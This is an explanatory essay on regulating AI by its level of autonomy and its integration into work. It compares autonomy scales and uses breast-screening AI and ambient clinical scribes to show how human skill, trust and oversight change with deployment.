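# Governing AI systems by their level of autonomy and integration

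## What it means to govern AI by level

Governing AI by level means ranking AI systems by how much they do without a person and requiring more of the ones that do more. Those requirements may include stronger evidence before sale, closer monitoring afterwards, a trained person on standby, or a limit on where the system can run. Rules for automated cars work this way, and regulators and researchers have applied the idea to aviation, medicine and AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools, often over many steps. The approach is appealing because a lane-keeping feature and a car with no driver should not face the same test. But a level describes the machine, while much of what goes wrong depends on what work the machine leaves to people and whether they stay good at it.

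### One image reader, four uses

Breast-screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for reading the images (mammograms), estimates that around 97% of them are normal. In Germany, as in many European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of colleagues confers and may recall her for further tests. AI products are used at several points in this process.

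Some radiologists use AI as a second opinion. They read the images themselves, consult the AI's marks or score if they want to, and decide. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes ten breast radiologists at an American academic centre who used a product called Transpara this way. Its output was "nonbinding advisory information". *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, used with Vara's product in German screening (the PRAIM study, 461,818 women), in which doctors had to commit to a reading first. An alert appeared only if the doctor had called the images unsuspicious and the AI had scored them as highly suspicious. Doctors saw 2,233 such alerts and changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which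 led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

In Sweden, Transpara was used mainly to sort images by risk. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to an AI-supported process. In the AI-supported process, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. HealthDay (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers (cancers that surface between screening rounds, after a clear result) per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 1.76 in the other arm. Jessie Gommers, the first author, stressed in comments carried by the oncology news site ecancer that the process still needs at least one radiologist to read the images.

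The AI can also draft a report for a doctor to sign. Vara's product pre-fills the report for images it confidently scores as normal, according to the maker's entry on Grand Challenge, a medical-imaging site. Products that write longer text are in development. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its Breakthrough Device designation to Aidoc's First Read, which drafts text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). A rival product also received the designation that year, according to the company release *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation speeds up FDA review but does not give a company permission to sell its product.

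In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for AI to read some breast screening images without a radiologist. According to *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026), the certificate covers organised screening but not women with symptoms. The AI reports only the images it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads every other image.

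One model can fill most of these roles. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists studies in which version 1.7.0 of Transpara ran as a display for both doctors, as a filter, as an independent reader and, in simulation, with no doctor at all. The models are not always identical, though. Vara uses different networks for its "normal" label and its alert, one tuned to miss as little as possible and the other to avoid false alarms. But even with a single model throughout, the doctor's position would change a great deal:

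| Use of the AI | What the doctor does | What stays in practice | If the AI misses a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Reads every image and weighs the AI's output | The whole task of reading | The doctor may still see it, unless the lack of a mark reassures them |
| Filter | Reads every image, mostly without a second reader | Reading, with less comparison against a colleague | One person can catch it instead of two |
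| Draft report | Checks a finished text against the image and signs | Checking, more than forming a view from scratch | The doctor has to notice something absent from the text |
| Only reader of low-risk images | Never sees these images | Reading doubtful and suspicious images | Nobody looks again until symptoms or the next round |

Data from PRAIM can be used to compare two uses of the same software. The AI labelled 56.7% of all examinations "normal". Radiologists in the AI-supported group still read those images, spending a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 for images with no label. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues then recalculated the results as if nobody had looked at the "normal" images. Detection was still 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, down from 17.6% higher, and the recall rate was now 15% lower. Relying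 on the labels alone would therefore have spared almost 1,900 women without cancer a recall, but missed 20 cancers. People can reasonably disagree about which use is better, and better software testing would not settle the disagreement. The second result is also only a calculation. Constantin points out that Vara's headline study tested a different mode from the one the company can now sell.

A Scottish study measured how much the results of an AI tool can depend on how it is used. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial tool on the mammograms of 10,889 women and compared 17 ways of using it, most of them simulated. When the tool rechecked images that two doctors had already cleared, it led to 11 more cancer diagnoses but raised recalls by 11.3% and workload by 6%. If it had replaced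 the second reader whenever it agreed with the first, at its setting with the fewest false alarms, it would have cut human reads by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading found. The simulations assume that readers perform equally well when their workload changes, as de Vries and colleagues acknowledge, but that assumption may well be wrong.

### Whose autonomy?

The word "autonomy" is ambiguous here because it can describe either an AI system or a practitioner. System autonomy is how far an AI system is designed to act without a person's involvement. Vara uses the word in this sense when it calls a product autonomous for reporting a case in place of a radiologist. A level of autonomy is a step on a scale of system autonomy, and several rival scales exist. Professional autonomy is a practitioner's authority and ability to decide by their own judgement. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis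 of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses the word in this sense. It compares three "levels of AI integration", and at the lowest, where two radiologists work with no AI, the human readers keep "full clinical autonomy".

PRAIM suggests that a system's autonomy and a doctor's professional autonomy are separate quantities, so a gain in one need not be a loss in the other. Its radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to open the AI viewer. Some used it to get through the "normal" images and then switched back to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had better zoom. The researchers had not expected this and had to rewrite their statistical plan. If a hospital installed the same product and forbade switching, its doctors would have less professional autonomy, but the system's autonomy would not change.

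Deskilling is losing a skill because a system now does the work. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish it from "upskilling inhibition", where trainees never get the practice that would have built the skill. They connect both to professional autonomy, because a doctor who mostly validates an AI's recommendations may lose the confidence, and eventually the competence, to overrule them. They concede that systematic evidence is lacking on when this happens and to whom.

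Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system whose failure could harm them. It is an attitude, so it can differ from what the person does with the output. A radiologist who distrusts the "normal" label may still give the image only a few seconds at the end of a long list. In screening, the doctor and the woman being screened might each trust the system or not, and she usually has no way to inspect it.

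Governance, finally, covers law, the approvals a product needs before sale, and the rules an organisation sets for itself. A device can hold approval for a level of autonomy that its customers' own rules forbid. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Vara's certificate is an approval under a separate law on medical devices. Neither obliges a screening programme to change how it reads images. In Germany, the programme follows a binding national guideline under which two radiologists read every case. Vara accepts that programmes will not adopt sole reading at once and that some guidelines do not yet permit it.

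### Bainbridge's argument

Much of the worry about skill goes back to *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks in which Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can make the human part of it harder.

She argues that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

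Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something is already wrong and the situation is unusual, so they need more skill than average at that moment. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

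Bainbridge thought the operator's job was no easier if it was only to watch the system and call for help. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the display, and somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. A worse problem is that the computer is there because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, yet the operator must then judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest spending on training.

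She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical, and that plants shut down automatically wherever stopping was simple and cheap. She did not conclude that plants should stop automating.

Not all of this carries over to mammograms. A plant operator takes over a process in motion and needs time to get a feel for its current state; Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to do this. A radiologist starts each case fresh and rarely has to act within seconds. Hard cases also don't become rare. If PRAIM's doctors had stopped reading the "normal" images, they would still have had about 200,000 examinations to read, with cancers more than twice as common among them (roughly 14 per 1,000 instead of 6). They would have kept plenty of practice on difficult images but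 lost steady exposure to ordinary ones, and it is unclear how much a reader's ability to spot abnormalities depends on that exposure.

Her argument applies much more directly to the fallback, meaning whoever or whatever takes over when a system fails. Vara's certified product includes a monitoring layer that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full human reading when these move outside set limits. The company compares it to an autopilot that tells the pilot when to take back control. This seems a fairly good answer to the monitoring problem, since nobody has to watch a screen where little happens, but it does little for the skill problem. At PRAIM's proportions, the radiologists would suddenly have more than twice as many examinations to read, many of a kind they had not seen for months or years, and the programme might by then have cut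 its staff to match the lighter load.

This leaves two separate questions. The first is how the tensions between professional autonomy, skill and trust change with the kind of system and the way people use it. The second is how rules should respond, and whether they should be based on a system's level. A rule based only on system autonomy would be strict with the AI that reads images alone and lenient with the one that drafts reports, because a doctor signs every draft. Whether that leniency is justified depends on how carefully the doctor looks at the image before signing.

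## How levels of autonomy are defined

A rule that is stricter for more autonomous systems needs a scale of autonomy. Several scales exist, and they do not all measure the same thing. One ranks systems by who makes a decision, and another by who has to step in when the system fails. The same image-reading system can therefore rank near the top of one scale and low on another.

### Ten levels for one decision

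Many later scales build on a table that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 while studying remotely operated underwater robots. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, describe its origins. Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet knew how to build a robot that could do such demanding work alone, so they set out the ways a person and a computer could share it. Most people now cite a shortened version:

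- At level 1 the person does everything.
- At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options: all of them at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4.
- At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- At level 6 the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.
- At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and the person hears about it afterwards: always at level 7, on request at level 8, and at level 9 only if the computer so decides.
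- At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of inattention. An AI that drafts a mammogram report for a doctor to sign is at level 5, and if the doctor is busy, the report is not filed. If the hospital set the software to file each draft after an hour unless someone objected, it would be at level 6, and a radiologist who had fallen behind would be approving reports by accident. The software decides at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in what the person finds out. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who has to audit the system.

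The original three-page table was more detailed than the list, with one column for the person's part, another for the computer's, and arrows showing which action depended on which. Its title also restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", a restriction usually missing from the shortened version. In the Swedish MASAI trial, the software decided how many radiologists would read each image, which puts it at level 7 or higher for that step, but it only advised on whether to recall a woman. It therefore makes little sense to ask for a product's level without specifying the decision. Johnson and colleagues note that Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

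### Four stages and the degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second question: which part of the task does the machine do? They divided a task into four stages, and a designer can automate each to a different level. In breast screening the stages would look roughly like this:

1. Acquiring information: the software moves suspicious images to the top of the doctor's list.
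2. Analysing it: the software turns what is in the image into an estimate of the chance of cancer.
3. Choosing an action: the software recommends recalling the woman or clearing her.
4. Carrying it out: the software issues the result.

The stages are largely independent. A computer could make a diagnosis alone and leave the treatment to a doctor, or a doctor's diagnosis could trigger an automatic choice of treatment.

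Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, needed some way to compare experiments on very different systems, so they combined stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

1. A higher level of automation within a stage is more automation.
2. Automation of a later stage is more automation than automation of an earlier one.
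3. It follows that a system with higher levels and more automated stages has more automation.

The measure is ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. Researchers have been able to use this ranking to pool results from many experiments, which broadly show that routine performance improves and recovery from failures worsens as the degree of automation rises. But the postulates cannot rank a system that fully automates an early stage against one that partly automates a later stage.

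One version of the image reader can automate more of the analysis than another but less of the choice about what to do. Version A does the whole analysis and gives the doctor a probability of cancer for every image, but the doctor alone decides whom to recall. Version B marks suspicious spots and leaves the doctor to work out what they are, but it also recommends whether to recall the patient. The doctor can reject that recommendation.

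Adding up points does not settle which version is more autonomous, because the ranking depends on how the stages are weighted. If each stage scores 0 for no automation, 1 for partial and 2 for full, version A scores 2 for analysis and 0 for choice, while version B scores 1 for each, so they tie at 2. If points for choice count double, B leads by 3 to 2. If points for analysis count double, A leads by 4 to 3. The postulates give no basis for choosing between these weights. Justifying any weights would require a scale with known distances between its steps, and it is doubtful that anyone could build one. The pooled experiments do not settle the question either, because none of them compared two systems of this kind. A regulator comparing the two products would therefore have no principled basis for calling either one more autonomous.

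### Six levels of driving

The most familiar scale comes from SAE International, an association of engineers that writes standards for vehicles and aircraft. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, sorts driving features into six levels. The current edition, from April 2021, kept the six levels of the June 2018 edition but added terms and clarified points that readers had often misunderstood, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is a technically equivalent text that SAE publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The two organizations have marked that text for revision but have not replaced it.

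The levels of driving automation are easiest to understand by asking three questions: who drives, who watches the road, and who is the fallback. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary chart, has a column for each.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No driving automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1. Driver assistance | Person, while the system either steers or controls speed | Person | Person |
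| 2. Partial driving automation | System steers and controls speed, under the person's supervision | Person | Person |
| 3. Conditional driving automation | System, within its operating domain | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4. High driving automation | System, within its operating domain | System | System |
| 5. Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

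At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over at any time, "with or without warning", as Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* puts it. At level 3 the system does the whole driving task while it is on, and the person becomes what J3016 calls a "fallback-ready user". If that person does not respond to a request to take over, the car may do something crude, such as stop in its lane. At level 4 the system has to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition" by itself, even after a complete power failure. A level 4 system is still limited to its operating domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work, while a level 5 system would not have such limits. Waymo's driverless taxis are level 4, as Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*.

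Three of SAE's choices matter for anyone who wants to copy the scale. The first is to assign the level to whichever feature is switched on, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in town.

SAE also assigns roles according to a feature's design, regardless of how people use it. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. This makes the scale easy to apply, since an engineer can work out a feature's level without observing drivers. It also means a feature keeps its level even if most of its users neglect the tasks it leaves to them.

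J3016 excludes warnings and momentary interventions, such as automatic emergency braking, because they do not change the driver's role. By the same reasoning, the scale would exclude the alerts in the German PRAIM study, because they warned doctors who were already doing the whole task. Yet those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. SAE's exclusion may be sensible for emergency braking, but in medicine it would leave out a system that considerably affects outcomes.

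J3016 also lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms, although many people describe its levels as levels of autonomy.

### Five roles for an agent's user

An agent may take dozens of steps, and the user could intervene at any of them, so *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and environment, and give it the same task at every level, which is to produce a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

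At level 1, the user is an operator. She plans the work and chooses the sources, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when she clicks a button, and completes her code. At level 2, she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she rewrites parts of it, and they split the work. For example, the agent might read and summarise papers while she handles the hypotheses and the data. If she catches it inventing references, she can take over its share.

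At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and asks her which literature to explore further or whether its references look reliable. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she may have no way to take control or freely edit what it produces. At level 4 she is an approver. The agent shows her its plan for information only, and contacts her when it reaches a login page, needs an access key for a tool or wants her to confirm the report's format. At level 5 she is an observer. She receives a finished report and can read a log of how the agent made it, but her only control is an emergency off switch.

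Because the agent's abilities never change in this example, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unsupervised on a simple job. This seems right as far as it goes. In breast screening, for example, researchers have run the same version of Transpara in several roles. A developer therefore cannot excuse a high level of autonomy by saying that the model simply became good enough for it.

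The separation is harder to keep up when it comes to measurement. Feng and colleagues propose to find an agent's level by first running it on a set of tasks with no help. If it does well enough, it is at level 5. If not, a user helps a little more in each round until it passes, and the help it needed determines its level. But an incompetent agent that never asks anybody anything would fail the early rounds and come out with a low level, although it would act without supervision if someone deployed it. The test partly measures capability, which is what the definition was meant to leave out. (They suggest the test as a way to support certificates that would cap an agent's level.)

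Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent that constantly consults the agent that assigned its task could be classified as level 3 with no person involved. A rule about human oversight would have to close that gap. Neighbouring levels can also differ very little in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own after one click of approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no click.

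### A level 3 that means something else

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) uses SAE's numbering, from 0 to 5, but puts the most important division between levels in a different place. At level 1 the software helps the dentist see or work faster, for example by highlighting parts of an X-ray. At level 2 it makes recommendations, which the dentist approves or rejects. At level 3 it carries out a defined task after the dentist starts it, such as guiding an implant drill along an approved path. At level 4 it plans and completes work in several steps and refers exceptions to a person. Level 5 is still hypothetical, but an example might be a mobile clinic that diagnoses patients and does simple treatments with no dentist supervising in real time.

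Shujaat places the turning point at level 3, because a system at that level acts on the patient or the clinical process rather than only informing the dentist. The dentist authorises the goal and the machine performs the action. Responsibility becomes shared, and the main danger is that the dentist will not be paying attention when the machine should be stopped.

Level 3 for dental implant robots means nearly the opposite of SAE's level 3 for cars. A level 3 car monitors the road itself, so the person inside can look away until it signals them to take over. A dentist using a level 3 implant robot has to supervise it throughout, ready to interrupt, which makes the robot much more like a level 2 car. Someone who assumed that level 3 meant the same thing in both fields could make a dangerous mistake about when it is safe to stop watching.

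Shujaat assigns levels to individual functions, so one implant system could have a level 2 module that outlines the anatomy and a level 3 module that guides the drill. Functions with the same autonomy can also carry different risks under the framework. Planning the stages of a set of orthodontic aligners is far easier to undo than cutting bone, even if the software works equally independently in both. When the criteria point to different levels, the highest level of execution that the system can perform determines the classification. The scale is one author's proposal, without empirical validation or formal consensus, and Shujaat expects the boundaries between levels to blur in practice.

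Treating execution as the point where risk increases makes sense for a drill, but less so for software that reads images, which can do harm without touching anyone if its output convinces a doctor that an abnormal image is normal. Shujaat does list automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against other evidence, as a risk at level 2. Experiments on automation failures suggest that risk increases before execution, when a system starts to recommend actions.

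The scales can place the image reader at very different levels. The placements below cover only the decision whether to recall a woman, and they are approximate because the scales weren't designed for mammograms.

| Use of the AI | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) | Shujaat (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | 4 at most | 1, operator | 1 or 2 |
| Draft report for signature | 5 | 4, approver | 2 |
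| Only reader of low-risk images | 7 or higher | 5, observer | 4 or 5 |

All three scales put the uses in the same order, but they differ on the level of the draft report. It is one step from the top for Feng and colleagues, because the doctor comes in only at the end, and near the bottom for Shujaat, because nothing happens until the doctor signs. A law that required extra testing "from level 3 upwards" would therefore cover it on the first scale but not on the second. Classing the doctor as an approver also assumes that she just signs. If she regularly rewrites the draft, then with the same software she is closer to a collaborator.

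### What levels hide about working together

Johnson and colleagues object to defining autonomy by levels at all. They argue that people and machines on a shared task depend on each other throughout, and that a level mostly records how the work is divided. To approve an action sensibly, a person needs to know what the action is, the reasoning behind it and how confident the computer is. The computer must be given the person's preferences and any constraints on the job. Suppose two systems draft mammogram reports. One shows the doctor which areas it found hard to assess and how sure it is, while the other produces a paragraph without that information. Both are at level 5 of the ten, but a doctor using the second system is much less able to catch a cancer it missed.

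They also doubt that the levels form an order. Offering options looks less autonomous than choosing between them, but a computer that filters the options has a great deal of power if the person cannot find out what it omitted. Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" can mean either self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine that can do every part of a job but starts only on command is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. Calling it "semi-autonomous" because it falls in the middle of a scale describes neither its ability nor its freedom from control.

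Another of their complaints is that almost any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. In the Urban Challenge, a US defence agency's contest for driverless vehicles, some cars could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. Those cars were fully autonomous if the task was only to follow an empty road. This is awkward for governance because a company could pick the task description that gives its product the level it wants.

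Other researchers share these doubts. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues count the idea of clearly separated levels among *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a paper they wrote partly in response to a US Defense Science Board report on autonomy. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with the human-factors researcher Kaber that existing models of automation may not describe what operators do in complex real-world systems.

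Defenders of levels can fairly reply that much of this criticism is aimed at scales that have been applied too broadly. The title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited it to one decision. SAE assigns a level to a feature within a stated domain, and Shujaat assigns one to a function. Those limits mostly solve the problem of task size, provided that someone other than the seller decides where the task begins and ends. The SAE levels also directly record whether the machine needs a person to take over, which may be the most important form of dependence for safety.

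Rules also need thresholds. Johnson and colleagues offer designers a way to list what the person and the computer need from each other at each step. That is useful for building a system, but not for deciding which of two finished products should go through a clinical trial. The approach would probably work better as a supplement to levels than as a replacement. For instance, a regulator could require any system at level 5 to show the approver its confidence and its reasons.

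### Can automation and human control rise together?

Scales like Sheridan and Verplank's put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so more of one means less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues that this is a false choice and that SAE repeated it. He draws automation and human control as two separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both.

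One of Shneiderman's examples is a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients. A simple drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation or control. An automated pump could vary the dose using data from sensors, but the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels. A third design lets patients squeeze a trigger when they want more, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a cap on the total. In his preferred design, the patient still squeezes the trigger, but software chooses a suitable dose for that patient and disease, explains the limits and prevents an overdose. A control centre monitors hundreds of pumps at once.

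The preferred design does sound like the best of the four pumps, but it is less clear that it escapes the trade-off between automation and human control. With the simple trigger, patients largely control both when they get a dose and how much they get. In the preferred design, they decide when to ask, but the software decides how much to give, quite possibly for good reasons. The whole task combines high automation with high human control because each applies to a different step. Sheridan and Verplank meant only to describe single steps, and for those their one-dimensional scale still works fairly well.

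Shneiderman's example of a phone camera supports his view better. The camera focuses automatically, and a user who sees that it has focused on a bush instead of a friend can tap the friend's face. The camera does the focusing almost every time, and the user keeps full power to correct it. This works because the mistake is visible on the screen and takes a second to fix. But a doctor can find a cancer that a draft report missed only by examining the image, which is the work the draft was meant to save.

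Shneiderman accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to act too fast for anyone to intervene. He also says that objective measures of control and autonomy still need to be developed. Until they exist, regulators would struggle to place a product on his second axis, whereas they can determine a feature's SAE level from its design. The two critiques also do not form a single alternative, because Johnson and colleagues want machines to behave more like teammates, while Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates.

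Still, his second axis captures how much control a person has in practice, which design-based levels miss. A hospital can give a radiologist the formal power to reject any draft but also a workload that leaves her no time to open the images. Under SAE's convention she would keep the role of reader, just as the inattentive driver keeps the role of driver. Assessing her actual control would require observing her at work, which J3016 does not call for.

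## Integration and complexity: what a level leaves out

A level of autonomy records what a system does without a person. It does not record how much work goes through the system, or what would happen if the system stopped. Those are matters of integration, meaning how deeply a system is built into the work around it. Four questions give a rough picture of it:

- What share of cases passes through the system?
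- What data and tools can it reach?
- What other work depends on its output?
- How quickly could people work without it?

A system's integration can change a great deal while its level of autonomy stays the same. Quirónsalud, a Spanish hospital network, built an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors used it in 2.7% of outpatient visits in September 2024 and in about 31% by the end of 2025. Doctors had to check every note throughout, so the scribe's level of autonomy did not change. But because the network handles roughly 725,000 outpatient visits a month, a fault that spoils one note in a thousand would have spoiled about 20 notes a month at the start and more than 200 by the end.

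Autonomy can also be high where integration is low. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for retinopathy, a form of eye damage, and gave results without a specialist checking the images. It caught 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. A clinic that lost this software could send its patients to an eye specialist instead, and little else in the clinic would change.

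| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low autonomy** | Transpara as an optional second opinion for a radiologist who reads every mammogram anyway | The AI scribe at the Cleveland Clinic, which drafts notes for clinicians to sign |
| **High autonomy** | The retinopathy test | Transpara in the Swedish MASAI trial, for the decision on how many radiologists read each mammogram |

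Transpara appears twice because integration, like autonomy, depends on how people use a product. The retinopathy test would move to the right-hand column if a health service used it for all its diabetic patients and stopped employing people who could do the job by hand.

### AI scribes in the clinic

An ambient scribe works in the background of the consultation, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs its draft. This puts it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the same as a system that drafts mammogram reports.

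The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, began its full rollout of the scribe in March 2025. More than 4,800 of its clinicians have since used it in over 3.5 million patient encounters, according to *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* by Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Ambience Healthcare, which sells the product. After a year, clinicians who had used the scribe at least 50 times were using it for 70% of eligible encounters.

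*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, explains that scribes can draft referrals, discharge letters and letters to patients as well as notes, and that a scribe connected to the health record can fill in the record itself. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, describe how hospitals use the note to set bills, trigger safety alerts, compile quality statistics and feed models that predict which patients are at risk. If a scribe leaves out a symptom, the omission can affect all of these, and the doctor who signed the note may never find out.

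Removing a scribe could be hard too. At the Cleveland Clinic, 60% of users agreed that the scribe had made them more likely to stay in practice, so a hospital that withdrew one might lose staff. Togunwa and Platt add that the choice of vendor and how deeply the scribe connects to the health record can lock a hospital in, and that a more accurate model would not undo this.

For clinicians using AI scribes, the main tension is between saving time and checking the draft. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. This saving is useful but modest, and careful checking could use up much of it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British GPs in August 2025, 141 were using scribes. Of those, 80% said they spent less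 time on documentation, but 32% saw errors often or always, most commonly when several people were talking or the patient had a complicated history. Because some errors are also hard to spot, Brady (2026) treats them as a legal as well as a medical danger in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*.

Patients have a stake in whether the microphone is on, but only 63% of the British users routinely asked for their consent. At Quirónsalud, a patient who refuses gets an ordinary consultation, with the side benefit that doctors still write some notes themselves.

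Hospitals have trouble telling whether doctors check AI drafts before signing them. Quirónsalud compares each draft with the signed version for similarity in meaning and reports 87% to 89% agreement. But a doctor who signs without reading produces 100% agreement, so the figure could rise because the drafts improved or because doctors stopped reading them. Alcázar-Peral and colleagues acknowledge that the figure does not measure accuracy against an independent record of what was said. Togunwa and Platt recommend that hospitals audit samples of notes and watch for gradual changes in quality, though they doubt that most have the staff to do it.

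Billing complicates the hospital's position, because a scribe's notes may support larger bills without being more accurate. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* that higher billing could help pay for a scribe but could also raise health spending.

Regulators have barely settled who is responsible. The FDA was still asking for comments on generative AI in August 2026, according to Reuter's *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (2026). Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety of generative AI medical devices. Louisiana, Rhode Island and California are creating their own requirements, which PYMNTS's *As AI Listens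 In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026) describes as a new burden for providers that work across state lines.

The case for treating scribes as infrastructure still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Togunwa and Platt found few studies that trace a scribe's errors into the systems that use its notes, and they concede that doctors' own notes have always contained errors, since people copy old mistakes from one visit to the next. They worry that a scribe's errors may be more uniform across patients and harder to notice. That seems plausible, and it is a reason to monitor scribes more closely than their level alone would suggest.

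### One reader instead of two

The MASAI trial, which ran at four Swedish sites from April 2021 to December 2022, measured how far a screening programme can come to depend on its software. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the images without them. Radiologists made every decision to recall a woman, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone.

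The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups. Each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from one group having better readers.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
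| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The first four rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

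The 44% fall in readings came almost entirely from dropping second readings. The software's score determined which examinations got a second reader. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group scored 10, so more than nine in ten women had one radiologist instead of two. The average fell from about 2.07 readings per woman to 1.15, counting the meetings where colleagues discuss doubtful cases. A radiologist still read every image, so a summary such as "AI halves the work of reading" can mislead.

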